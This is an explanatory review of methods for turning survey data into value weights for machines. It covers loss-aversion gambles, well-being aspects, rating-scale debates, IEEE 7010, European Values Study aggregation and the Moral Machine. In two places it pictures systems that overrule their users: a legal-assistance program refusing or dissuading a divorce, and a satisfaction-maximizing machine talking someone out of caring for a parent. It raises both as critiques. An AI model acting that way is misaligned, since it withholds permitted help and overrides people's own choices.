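Participants guessed how satisfied five imaginary people, A to E, would be, based on short descriptions called vignettes. Person A loves their respected, well-paid job, sees a lot of family and friends, and plays sport almost every day. Person C has a dull job that covers the essentials, wishes for closer family ties, and struggles to find time for sport. Person E is physically unable to work, struggles to pay the bills, and always feels lonely. The median guesses for A to E were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

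Participants then chose between a certain life and a gamble. In the personal version, they imagined a medical decision, such as whether to accept life B for certain or take a treatment that would lead to life A if it worked and life C if it failed. In the social version, they imagined being policymakers who had to choose between a policy that gave everybody life B and one that gave some people life A and the rest life C. They would live under the policy themselves, without knowing whether they would gain or lose. The idea goes back to the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which society people would choose if they did not know their own place in it.

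The first gamble carried a 1-in-2 chance of the worse life. If the participant refused, the chance dropped to 1 in 5, then 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to one in a million. The researchers wanted the chance *p* at which the person would be indifferent, where:

*U*(middle) = *p* × *U*(worse) + (1 – *p*) × *U*(better)

*U* is the person's utility function. Loss aversion is the size of the loss divided by the size of the gain, and the equation above reduces it to a simple ratio:

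loss aversion = (*U*(middle) – *U*(worse)) / (*U*(better) – *U*(middle)) = (1 – *p*) / *p*

Someone who refuses a 1-in-2 risk but accepts 1 in 5 must be indifferent at some risk between 0.5 and 0.2. Cooper and colleagues take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, √(0.5 × 0.2), or 0.316. Loss aversion is then 0.684 / 0.316, or about 2.2, so for this person, falling from B to C is 2.2 times as bad as rising from B to A is good. A value of 1 would mean that equal steps up and down count equally, as they do in an ordinary average.

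| Last risk refused | First risk accepted | Estimated *p* | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 2 | 0.707 | 0.4 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 0.316 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 0.141 | 6.1 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.032 | 30.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.003 | 315 |

These steps are coarse. A person recorded as 2.2 could have a true value anywhere from 1 to 4.

The gambles overlap, so the researchers can chain them into a curve. If someone who always gives the 2.2 answer loses 1 unit of utility in falling from A to B, they lose 2.2 from B to C, 4.7 from C to D, and about 10 from D to E. For someone who always gives the 6.1 answer, the last loss would be more than 220 times the first. Small differences in the answers therefore lead to very different weights for people at the bottom.

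Excluding gambles that involved death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. The median loss aversion was 2.2 for personal gambles and 4.0 for social ones. Cooper and colleagues report that 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk, although this figure appears to include ties, judging by the column heading in their results. People who took more risks for themselves also tended to take more for others, with a correlation of 0.62.

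Aversion to inequality was not clearly related to political views, as its correlation with a left-right scale was –0.05. With a sample of about 270 people, the true correlation could plausibly lie between –0.17 and 0.07, so the study rules out a strong link but not a weak one. The researchers suggest that questions about life satisfaction don't trigger party loyalties the way questions about money do.

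It is less certain that the social gambles measured aversion to inequality. The unequal policy left some people worse off than the equal one would have, so a participant might refuse it because she doesn't want to harm anybody, even if she doesn't object to existing inequality. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that people may refuse because they have learned to be careful with others' lives, since real outcomes are uncertain, or because they don't know what the others would want. A designer would need to know which explanation is right, because a rule against causing harm and a weight on equality lead to different actions.

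### What the curves do to an average

Suppose one person rates her life 9 and another rates his 4. The mean is 6.5. If utility is the square root of the rating, so that each extra point adds less than the last, their utilities are 3 and 2, which average 2.5. Two people who both rated their lives 6.25 would have the same average utility, since 2.5² = 6.25. This figure is the *equal equivalent*, the rating that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For someone with a loss aversion of 2.2 at every level, utility curves more sharply than the square root, and the equal equivalent of 9 and 4 is about 5.4.

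Averaging the square roots of scores instead of the scores themselves can reverse a decision. If two people score 9 and 4, one policy might raise the first person to 10, and another might raise the second to 4.8. The first policy has the higher mean, 7.0 against 6.9. But averaging the square roots and squaring the result gives 6.66 for the first policy and 6.74 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

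Cooper and colleagues applied their participants' curves to the ONS data for 2023, when the national mean was 7.45.

| Gambles used | Combined by | Equal equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Mean utility | 6.99 |
| Personal | Median utility | 6.80 |
| Social | Mean utility | 6.53 |
| Social | Median utility | 5.69 |

The lowest figure means that a typical participant might accept a fall of about 1.8 points in average life satisfaction in return for complete equality. The range is wide because the figures depend on which gambles the researchers used and how they combined people's answers. The choice between mean and median alone changes the social figure by 0.84 points.

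Averaging utilities also requires a way to compare them between people, which Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. The researchers divided each person's utilities by their standard deviation across the UK population, which gives every curve the same spread and, in one sense, equal influence on the mean. A participant who is desperate to avoid the worst lives then has most of that influence at the bottom of the scale and little on the difference between a 7 and a 9. Like scoring everyone's outcomes from 0 to 1, this method treats all participants' feelings as equally strong overall.

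The results also depend heavily on the roughly 6% of the population who gave a rating below 5, because the curves are steepest there. Because the ONS estimates are less certain at the low end, the researchers grouped all ratings from 0 to 4 together. A steep curve would treat a 0 and a 4 very differently, so the grouping matters more here than it would for a mean.

Another difficulty is that people are bad at judging small probabilities. If someone refuses a one-in-a-million risk because it feels like one in 500, the refusal says little about how much worse the bad outcome is. Psychologists describe this with a weighting function that turns a stated probability *p* into the weight *w* that it gets in a decision:

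*w*(*p*) = *δp*^*γ* / (*δp*^*γ* + (1 – *p*)^*γ*)

Gonzalez and Wu estimated the two constants in 1999. Their median participant had a *δ* of 0.77 and a *γ* of 0.44, which give a one-in-a-million chance about 2,000 times its proper weight. With this correction, loss aversion becomes *w*(1 – *p*) / *w*(*p*), so a value of 2.2 falls to about 1.5 and a value of 30.6 falls to about 5.3. The gap between the national mean and its equal equivalent shrinks from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74 points. With the constants of their most extreme participant, the gap is at most 0.36 points.

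The result therefore changes in size but not in direction. Gonzalez and Wu tested no probability below 1 in 100, so the correction for smaller probabilities is an extrapolation. Cooper and colleagues also point out that correcting people's choices is delicate in a democracy, because the researcher is claiming to know voters' preferences better than the voters do. A designer has to decide whether to correct the caution as a mistake or respect it as a preference.

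The sample limits how these figures can be used. The 300 participants were all in the UK and came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. The researchers set quotas for age, sex and party, but 141 participants (47%) supported Labour, which won about 34% of the vote in the 2024 general election. The individual statistical models of personal choices fitted well for only 53% of participants, and each person answered too few social gambles for the researchers to estimate the error in the social curves.

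About 17% of respondents did not complete all the main gambles. Some said they lacked context, some did not want to decide for others, and some were uncomfortable with questions about death. 90% completed the nonlethal gambles. The missing answers may not be random, because a person who thinks it is wrong to trade one life against another is likely to stop answering, and the curves would then describe only people who were willing to make such trades.

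### Weights for more than satisfaction

Gambles like these still treat life satisfaction as the only thing that matters, but people sometimes choose an option that they expect to give them less of it. In 2012 the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described pairs of options to survey respondents. For instance, one job paid $140,000 but left time for only six hours' sleep, while another paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half. The researchers asked people which option they would choose and which they thought would make their lives go better. The answers usually agreed, but there were systematic differences. People also cared about their family's happiness, their control over their lives, their sense of purpose and their social status, even when these did not raise their own predicted well-being.

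One response is to trust people's satisfaction ratings over their choices, because people can mispredict what will make them happy and may regret taking a job that leaves them less time to sleep. This works when the choice is a mistake. But a machine that maximized life satisfaction would also talk someone out of caring for a sick parent, even if she had chosen to do it knowing it would make her less satisfied.

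Benjamin and his colleagues instead asked people to weigh the things they care about. *Web Appendix to "Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction"* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2013) describes how they first compiled a list of these things, 136 "aspects" of well-being. They started from existing happiness surveys, psychological questionnaires and lists by philosophers and economists, including Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum. Eleven research assistants then searched 34 articles and four books for anything missing.

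The team listed two similar aspects separately if they could imagine someone wanting one without wanting the other. They split larger goods into parts, so religion became several aspects, including having people around who share one's beliefs and taking part in meaningful ceremonies. They excluded freedom from death and anything about an afterlife, because no available technology could provide them. They phrased every aspect so that more of it would be better. For example, the ONS question on anxiety became "you not feeling anxious".

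Of the 136 items, 113 concerned the respondent's own life and 23 concerned public matters. The researchers rewrote 108 of the personal items to apply to everyone in the nation. This let them ask people what they want for others as well as for themselves, which is important for machine ethics.

In the main paper, published in 2014, about 4,600 Americans chose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects at once. If people are evenly split between 10 more points of health and 15 more points of financial security, one point of health has 1.5 times the weight of one point of security. The highest weights went to aspects related to family, health, security, values, freedom, happiness and life satisfaction. Life satisfaction was therefore one of several things that people would give up something else to get.

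This method comes closer than a happiness survey to providing the weights a care robot needs, because it derives them from people's choices. A designer could ask people to trade off health against control over personal information, for themselves or for everyone. The method also offers a way to combine the four ONS questions without having experts set the weights.

The method has its own difficulties. The weights apply to small changes from people's current situation, so a weight on safety that holds for a small risk may be much too low for a fatal one. The choices are also hypothetical. Aspects can overlap, so if the list includes both a family's happiness and the overall well-being of "you and your family", adding them counts some of the same happiness twice. To avoid this, Benjamin and colleagues separate fundamental aspects, which people want for their own sake, from broad summary measures,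 which combine several aspects, but deciding which are fundamental still takes judgement.

### Whether a 7 means the same to everyone

All of these methods use ratings, and the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019) that averages of ratings can mislead. They note that a 7 is higher than a 6, but nobody has shown that the step from 6 to 7 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. If the steps are unequal, the group with the higher average rating can be less happy on average.

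If half the people in one town answer 9 and half answer 4, their mean is 6.5, which is higher than in a town where everyone answers 6. But if each step down the scale is a drop in real satisfaction more than about 1.18 times as large as the step above it, the second town has the higher average satisfaction. Equal and unequal steps both keep the answers in the same order, so ordinal data cannot show which is correct.

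If one town has at least as large a share of people at or above every point on the scale, no such stretching can change the order of the two averages. Bond and Lang reply that this condition is not enough, because people who give the same answer may differ in how satisfied they are. They re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in each with a rescaling they considered plausible.

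Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik answered this in 2020 by asking how uneven the scale would have to be to reverse a finding. For several standard findings, they concluded that a reversal was either impossible or required people to use the scale very unevenly. This is useful because designers can calculate the same kind of threshold for their own case. The threshold in the two-town example is only 1.18, so that comparison could easily be reversed. If a robot moved patients from 4 to 6 and left everyone else's score unchanged, no stretching of the scale could turn that into a loss.

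There is also some evidence that the steps on the scale are roughly even. In a 2021 handbook, Paul Frijters and Christian Krekel argue that a numbered scale encourages people to treat each step as the same size, that errors in predicting ratings are about as large at the bottom as at the top, and that people can guess others' ratings fairly well. Cooper and colleagues accept that the steps may be even but deny that this justifies a simple average. People may think the step from 3 to 4 matters more than the step from 8 to 9, even if both represent the same amount of satisfaction. In their view, the arguments for even steps confuse how people perceive the scale with how much they value each point on it.

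People may also use the numbers differently. One person may save 10 for perfection while another gives it for any good week. In 2014 Viola Angelini and colleagues compared people over 50 in ten European countries using vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary lives for people to rate. They found that differences in the use of the scale explained much of the gap between countries in reported life satisfaction. If Danes and Italians rate the same imaginary life differently, researchers can use the difference to correct the ratings people in each country give their own lives.

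Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and others tested a broader correction in 2023 with about 3,350 online workers. They asked calibration questions, which should have the same answer for everybody. Some were vignettes, and others were about things unrelated to well-being, such as how dark a shape looked. People differed considerably in how they used the scales, and these differences were related to age, sex and other characteristics. Correcting for the differences in scale use changed some results about well-being but not others.

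The median ratings of the 2025 vignettes fell at even intervals from 10 down to 2, which is more reassuring about the typical answer. But medians can hide large individual differences, and 5.1% of participants put at least one life in the wrong order. Some pilot participants explained that a perfect life would lack challenge. Cooper and colleagues excluded such answers as misunderstandings, although they could also reflect a view about what makes a life satisfying. The people in the national ONS survey never rated the vignettes, so the national figure also assumes that they use the scale the same way as the 297 people who did.

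Vignettes correct for differences in how people use the scale only if everyone pictures the same life and judges it by the same standard. Someone who has lived with a disability may know that person E could be quite content, while someone else's low guess might reflect ignorance more than a different use of the scale. People also adapt to their circumstances, which makes their ratings of their own lives harder to interpret.

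Differences in how people use the scale do little harm in a randomized experiment if they are unrelated to which patients get a robot, because they will be similar in both groups and mostly cancel out. They do more harm when they change along with the thing being measured. ONS found that people give more positive answers by telephone than face to face, and the pandemic moved almost every interview to the telephone in 2020. ONS adjusted its figures where it could, but someone who carelessly compared results across that year could mistake the change in method for a change in people's lives. People would also have a reason to exaggerate if governments or machines began to act on the ratings.

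### What IEEE 7010 asks designers to do

Engineers already have a voluntary standard for using such data. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7010 in 2020 as a recommended practice for assessing how autonomous and intelligent systems affect human well-being. Cooper and colleagues describe the standard as current best practice.

Designers who follow it first identify the people the system will affect, including those who never use it, and consult them. They then choose indicators from twelve areas, among them life satisfaction, feelings, health, work, community and the environment, and combine them in a dashboard. Next they plan how to collect the data, ideally with a baseline from before the system's introduction. They use the results to improve the system, and repeat the process over its lifetime. For a care robot, the dashboard might include residents' life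 satisfaction and loneliness, missed doses, and nurses' job satisfaction. Established questions, such as those from the ONS, would let the care home compare its residents with the wider population.

The standard helps designers notice effects, but it doesn't tell them how to weigh one indicator against another. If the robot reduces missed doses but increases loneliness, the dashboard shows both changes, and the designers must decide which matters more. The weights from Benjamin and his colleagues could help them decide, as could a survey of the residents.

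Using the indicators as a target for a machine is harder than using them to check on one. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists the difficulties. One is that so many things affect well-being that designers can rarely trace a change to a particular feature. Another is that life satisfaction changes slowly, while a video service can adjust its recommendations many times a day. Its designers may then give the algorithm a faster substitute, such as how users feel just after watching, which may not follow satisfaction with life as a whole.

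Cooper and colleagues are cautious about giving their curves to a machine. They recommend that no system that needs such utilities operate without human supervision now, and perhaps ever. They would also treat human rights as fixed limits.

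## The European Values Study and the value systems of countries

A values survey asks people what they consider important and what they find acceptable, including in other people's lives, while a happiness survey asks how their own lives are going. A happily married man might rate his life highly whatever he thinks of divorce. His answer on whether divorce can be justified is closer to what a designer of machine ethics needs, because it is a judgement about conduct.

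The European Values Study (EVS) has asked such questions since 1981, with a new wave about every nine years. The 2017 wave covered 36 countries. Researchers in machine ethics have used three of its questions, which Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, describe as follows:

- How important is religion in your life? (1 for very important to 4 for not at all important)
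- Can divorce always be justified, never be justified, or something in between? (1 for never to 10 for always)
- Do you agree that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples? (1 for strong agreement to 5 for strong disagreement)

### From answers to a value system

In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) used these questions to estimate a value system for each of 34 countries. A *value system* is a ranking or weighting of values, with an account of how actions promote each value. The account matters because people who share a value can disagree about what it requires. In the paper's example, Western mourners show respect by wearing black, while Asian cultures may favor white.

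The researchers first chose two values, religiosity and permissiveness. They used the share of people who called religion important (answers 1 and 2) as each country's weight on religiosity, and the remaining share as its weight on permissiveness. In Denmark 24% called religion important, so its weights were 0.24 for religiosity and 0.76 for permissiveness.

They then estimated how far divorce and adoption by same-sex couples promote each value. They divided each country's respondents into religious and non-religious people and converted each group's answers to a scale from –1 to 1. They used the religious group's answers as the estimates for religiosity and the non-religious group's as the estimates for permissiveness.

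| Country | Weight on religiosity | Divorce (religious) | Divorce (non-religious) | Adoption (religious) | Adoption (non-religious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Germany | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Lithuania | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.21 | –0.56 | –0.50 |
| Azerbaijan | 0.60 | –0.32 | –0.13 | –0.83 | –0.85 |
| Georgia | 0.94 | –0.50 | –0.32 | –0.71 | –0.60 |

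With a weighted sum like the care robot's, adoption would score 0.41 in Denmark (0.24 × 0.25 + 0.76 × 0.46) and –0.70 in Georgia.

Three questions are too few to support these labels. None of them measures how much people value permissiveness, and the weight on permissiveness is only the share of people who do not call religion important. In Azerbaijan those people judge adoption by same-sex couples slightly more harshly than religious people do, so "permissive" is the wrong word for them. The adoption figures come from a question about whether same-sex couples make good parents, and someone who doubts that they do might still think the law should let them adopt.

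The share of people who find a value important is also not an ethical weight, because it doesn't measure how much they would give up for that value. A country where everyone finds religion fairly important but would give up a lot of it for other things gets a weight of 1, while a country where half the population would give up none of it and the other half doesn't care gets 0.5. To measure ethical weights, researchers would have to ask people about trade-offs between values, as Benjamin and his colleagues did for well-being.

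Lera-Leri and colleagues present the case as a simplified example of their method, not a realistic picture of European values. They used only part of the EVS, whose question about what can be justified also covers tax cheating, bribery and euthanasia, among other things.

### Total disagreement and the largest disagreement

To combine the countries, the researchers looked for the value system closest to all of them. "Closest" can have several meanings, and a single formula covers a whole family of them. For one weight, the disagreement between the countries' weights *x*ᵢ and a proposed common weight *x* is:

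disagreement = (sum over all countries of *v*ᵢ × |*x*ᵢ – *x*|^*p*)^(1/*p*)

Here *v*ᵢ is the voting power of country *i*, and *p* is a number the designer picks that is at least 1. The aggregation rule chooses the *x* with the least disagreement. When *p* is 1, the rule minimizes total disagreement and the answer is the median. When *p* is 2, large disagreements count for more and the answer is the mean. As *p* approaches infinity, only the largest disagreement matters, and the answer is the midpoint between the two most extreme countries.

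Suppose that three countries have equal votes and put weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on a value.

| *p* | Common weight | Total disagreement | Largest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 (median) | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.467 (mean) | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| Infinity | 0.55 (midpoint) | 0.95 | 0.35 |

A *p* of 3 gives 0.517, between the mean and the midpoint. Voting power does not affect the midpoint, which is the limit as *p* grows. If the country at 0.9 had ten times as many people as each of the others and votes were proportional to population, the median would be 0.9 and the mean 0.79, but the midpoint would still be 0.55.

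Lera-Leri and colleagues call the median rule utilitarian and the midpoint rule egalitarian. Using these names means assuming that equal distances from the common weight are equal losses, but the survey has no data for that interpersonal comparison.

The calculation is easy. For all 34 countries, the larger of the two problems has 272 rows of data and eight unknowns, and the researchers used an algorithm that reliably finds the answer for any *p*.

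### One Europe, several answers

*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) compared four values of *p*, first with one vote per country and then with votes proportional to population. The adoption scores below are weighted sums of the combined judgements.

| *p* | Religiosity (equal votes) | Religiosity (by population) | Adoption (equal votes) | Adoption (by population) |
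|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | –0.17 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | –0.13 | –0.03 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | –0.12 | –0.07 |
| Infinity | 0.580 | 0.580 | –0.12 | –0.12 |

With population votes, Europe prefers permissiveness when *p* is 1 or 2 and religiosity when it is 3 or more. Adoption gets a positive score in only one of the eight cases. The survey answers are the same in every case, so these reversals come entirely from the designer's choices.

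Some of the figures are also fragile. With equal votes and a *p* of 1, the researchers report a slight preference for religiosity, but the algorithm could just as well have returned a weight of 0.49, which reverses the preference. Half of the 34 countries have a weight of 0.48 or less and the other half have 0.51 or more, so every number between 0.48 and 0.51 gives the same total disagreement. Sampling error alone could move the countries nearest the middle, Lithuania and Russia, across the 0.5 line, and a later wave of the survey might too.

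At the other end of the family, the figure of 0.58 depends only on two countries, Czechia at 0.22 and Georgia at 0.94. The other 32 could change their answers to anything in between without affecting it. If Georgia had not taken part, the most religious country would have been Montenegro at 0.87, and the figure would have been 0.545.

This kind of fairness is strange when the voters are countries. Georgia is a voter with fewer than four million people, while the roughly 30 million people in Germany who call religion important are counted only as part of a national weight of 0.36. A rule meant to protect minorities then protects only those that have their own country. For the weights, the population-weighted mean avoids this problem because it roughly equals the share of all people in the 34 countries who call religion important (49.5%). The same caution applies to other weights calculated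 by country, such as those from the Moral Machine's driving dilemmas.

### Residents instead of countries

The 2024 paper also estimated value systems for individuals. In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and to explain their choices in writing. The options ranged from letting the municipality take the lead to letting the market decide. Researchers read the explanations and found five common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

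A method by Siebert and colleagues turns each resident's answers into a ranking of these values. It starts from a table of which values are relevant to which policies, and corrects the table for each person. If someone justifies a policy with a value that the table doesn't link to it, the method adds the link. Each value's score is the total number of points the person gave to the policies it is relevant to. Suppose a resident gives four policies 30, 40, 10 and 20 points. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to all four and gets 100, while cooperation and leadership are each relevant to the first three and get 80. If her explanations mention cooperation but never leadership, cooperation ranks above leadership.

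This is better evidence than the EVS questions provide, because people made a trade-off and gave their reasons. But combining the 795 value systems showed a weakness in the rules at both ends of the family. The midpoint rule gave all five values the same rank. In a group that large, somebody will put almost any value first and somebody else will put it last, so the midpoint doesn't reflect what most people think. The median rule left the combined table of links between values and policies empty, as if no policy served any value, because no link appeared for half of the residents. The most common link, between leadership and a municipality that takes the lead, appeared for only 45%. The mean kept more information. It put cost-effectiveness first, with an average rank of 2.14, then nature and landscape at 2.53, with the other three tied at about 2.9.

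### Separate agreements

A compromise can also fail to represent anybody. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) imagine two people who both rank security first, but one thinks widespread gun ownership promotes it and the other thinks strict gun control does. If their judgements of gun ownership are 1 and –1, the average is 0. The combined value system then ranks security first but is neutral on gun ownership, which neither person would accept.

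Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues avoid this by allowing several agreements. In their method, a software agent represents each country and starts with that country's value system. Each agent has a tolerance, which limits how far its value system may be from those of the agents it links to. In each round, an agent moves a little towards its linked agents, while its own starting position pulls it back. A link breaks if two agents get too far apart, and new links can form. Eventually each linked group settles on one value system. The method is decentralized, so no central computer needs to hold everyone's data.

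The researchers tried three tolerances on the EVS data from 36 countries. The strictest produced 11 groups, the middle one produced two, and the loosest put all the countries in one. With two groups, most Eastern European countries joined Italy and Portugal in a group that leaned towards religiosity, while the other, mainly Western European group leaned towards permissiveness. The average difference in weight on religiosity between two countries in the same group was 0.23 with one group, about 0.11 with two, and 0.01 with 11.

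Smaller groups nearly always fit their members better, and 36 groups of one country each would fit perfectly, so a good fit cannot determine how many groups there should be. That number depends on the tolerance. The researchers set it at the same level for every country, based on the distances between the countries, and no government or public said how much it was willing to concede.

The formula for a country's loss also favors extreme positions. It divides each change in a weight by one minus the country's own weight, then squares the result. Moving Georgia's weight on religiosity by 0.1 adds (0.1 / 0.06)², or about 2.8, to its loss, while the same move adds only about 0.04 to Russia's. If the two countries had to agree on a weight, it would be about 0.93, although the halfway point is 0.725. It is reasonable to assume that people resist changes to what they care about most, but this formula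 gives Georgia almost all the influence over the common weight.

The paper also states that the religious group judged divorce and adoption more favorably than the permissive group did. But in the country figures from 2022, the most religious countries judge both harshly, so the labels on the two groups' results are probably swapped.

Separate agreements suit a machine that works in one place. A care robot in Lisbon could use the weights of the first group, which includes Portugal and Eastern Europe, and a care robot in Stockholm could use the weights of the second. An online service that connects people in both cities would still need a way to choose between the two sets of weights.

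### Learning value systems from choices

People must write the questions for surveys like these and decide which value each one represents. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, tried to learn more of the value system from pairwise comparisons. They used a Swiss dataset in which 388 train travellers each made nine choices between two routes, 3,492 in all. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains.

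The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices: saving time, saving money and comfort. Neural networks learned to score each route on each value, and a weighted sum of the scores gave the route's total *S*. The model then predicted choices with a standard formula:

probability of choosing A over B = *e*^*S*(A) / (*e*^*S*(A) + *e*^*S*(B))

Equal totals give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. To find groups, the algorithm assigns each traveller to the set of weights that best predicts her choices, adjusts each set to fit the people assigned to it, and repeats. It also makes occasional random changes in case it has settled on a poor solution.

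A single value system matched 80.7% of an average traveller's choices, and three value systems matched 84.5%. The three systems divided the travellers into a group of about 262 people that gave comfort a weight of 0.92, one of 88 that gave time 0.70, and one of 38 that gave cost 0.89. Business travellers made up 23% of the time group but only 9% of the whole sample. The algorithm had no data on the purpose of anyone's trip, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences between travellers.

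The weights are harder to interpret. The single value system put 99% of its weight on comfort, but the researchers suspect this doesn't mean that the Swiss are indifferent to how long a journey takes or what it costs. They had defined one route as more comfortable than another if it had both fewer changes and a shorter interval between trains. In the 28% of cases where these two features did not favour the same route, the definition did not constrain the model's comfort scores, so training may have adjusted them to predict choices better. A learned value can therefore end up measuring something other than what its name suggests.

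The researchers again chose the number of groups themselves. Their own index, which is higher when groups are distinct and fit their members well, was highest for two groups. They chose three because two groups matched only 81.5% of choices, hardly more than a single group did.

Researchers are extending similar methods to sequences of decisions, where each choice affects the next. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) tests one for individual agents in simulations of firefighting and road travel, and Billhardt (2026) proposes one for whole societies. These methods need fewer surveys, but they learn from behavior, and a traveller who always takes the cheapest train does not necessarily think a machine should put cost first for everyone.

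### From attitudes to instructions

Abia and colleagues suggest judging a combined value system by the decisions it leads to, and choosing the one whose decisions differ least from those the individual value systems would lead to. Comparing decisions can show that a dispute about aggregation makes no difference. For example, the care robot tells the doctor about a missed dose if the weight on safety is above 0.57. If three countries put weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on safety, the median (0.3), the mean (0.47) and the midpoint (0.55) are all below that, so the robot keeps quiet under all three rules. If the switching point were 0.5, the robot would tell the doctor only under the midpoint rule, against the preference of two of the three countries.

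To apply the test, someone must still know which decision each value system supports, and people's attitudes may not show that. Suppose a woman in Georgia asks a legal assistance program to fill in her divorce papers. Divorce has a score of about –0.49 in Georgia's estimated value system, so a program that followed that system would refuse or try to talk her out of the divorce. But the EVS asked people whether divorce can be justified, and many who think it rarely can might still want the program to fill in the form. They may believe that the decision is hers, or that a machine should not enforce their morals. To find out, researchers would have to ask them what the program should do.

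## The Moral Machine: millions of answers about driverless cars

The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, asked visitors directly what a driverless car should do when its brakes failed. Each dilemma had one outcome if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Swerving would kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, and after 13 dilemmas they could answer questions about themselves.

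In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The dilemmas varied nine factors: whether the car swerved, and whether it spared humans or pets, more people or fewer, the young or the elderly, men or women, the fit or the less fit, people of high or low status, passengers or pedestrians, and legal crossers or jaywalkers. The researchers wanted so many decisions because these factors combine into millions of possible scenarios, far more than an ordinary survey can cover.

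Anyone with an internet connection could take part, so the participants were self-selected. About 493,000 visitors answered the optional questions about themselves. They were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties.

### What the visitors chose

The researchers measured each preference by comparing how often visitors spared characters with a given feature and characters without it, averaging over everything else in the dilemmas. Young characters were spared 49 percentage points more often than elderly ones. In a direct choice between young and old, the two rates must add up to 100%, so this is a split of roughly 75 to 25.

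The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Visitors also tended to spare people who crossed legally, people of high status, the fit, women and pedestrians, and they slightly preferred the car to stay on course.

Awad and colleagues compared these results with rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017. The commission put human life above animal life, as the visitors did. It left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but it prohibited any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the three strongest preferences. The researchers don't conclude that governments must follow the public on this, but they warn that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain that choice when a car kills a child.

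Visitors' age, sex, education, income, politics and religion each shifted the preferences by less than 10 points, and none reversed a preference.

Countries differed in a more systematic way. The researchers described each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by its nine preferences, then grouped the most similar countries into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of high status. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties. It had a stronger preference for sparing the young, people of high status, women and the fit, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. People in richer countries with stronger legal institutions were also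 less willing to spare jaywalkers.

Some of these preferences may come from the website's design, which made visitors pick one of two groups to spare. In 2020 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray also let people choose a car that ignored the difference between the groups. Most people chose this option for features such as sex and social status. Someone who spares an executive over a homeless man when forced to choose may still not want cars to take social status into account.

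### From 18 million comparisons to one set of weights

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used an earlier batch of the same data to build a system that makes the choice itself. They had 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, about 14 each. They intended the system only for cases where the car cannot avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

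The system describes each outcome with 23 features. One records whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, and another whether they are crossing legally. Twenty more count the characters of each type, such as men, pregnant women, female doctors and dogs, and the last is the total number of characters. Each voter has a weight for every feature, and an outcome's score *S* is the weighted sum. The model then predicts the voter's choices:

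probability of choosing A over B = Φ(*S*(A) – *S*(B))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a lead of 0 into 50%, a lead of 1 into 84% and a lead of 2 into 98%. For each voter, an algorithm searches for the weights that make that person's answers most probable. The researchers then average the 1.3 million sets of weights, one feature at a time, to get a single set for society.

The car then has little to compute. Suppose the average weights are 1.0 for sparing a child, 0.6 for sparing an adult and –0.3 for crossing illegally. (These numbers are invented, and the other features are left at zero.) One jaywalking child scores 0.7 and two adult passengers score 1.2, so the car spares the adults. With all 23 features, the car needs 23 multiplications for each option, so it has enough time to calculate the scores before acting.

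The individual weights are much less reliable than the average. Each person gave 14 answers, but each person's model has 23 weights, so many different sets of weights usually fit those answers equally well. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons may be too few for accurate models of individuals, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. Later work by Richard Kim and others improved the predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that each person's answers help estimate everyone else's weights.

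The average also contains an interpersonal comparison. The model assumes that everyone's choices are equally random, so it gives larger weights to people who answer consistently. These people therefore influence the average more than erratic voters do, although nobody chose this on ethical grounds.

### What the theorem guarantees

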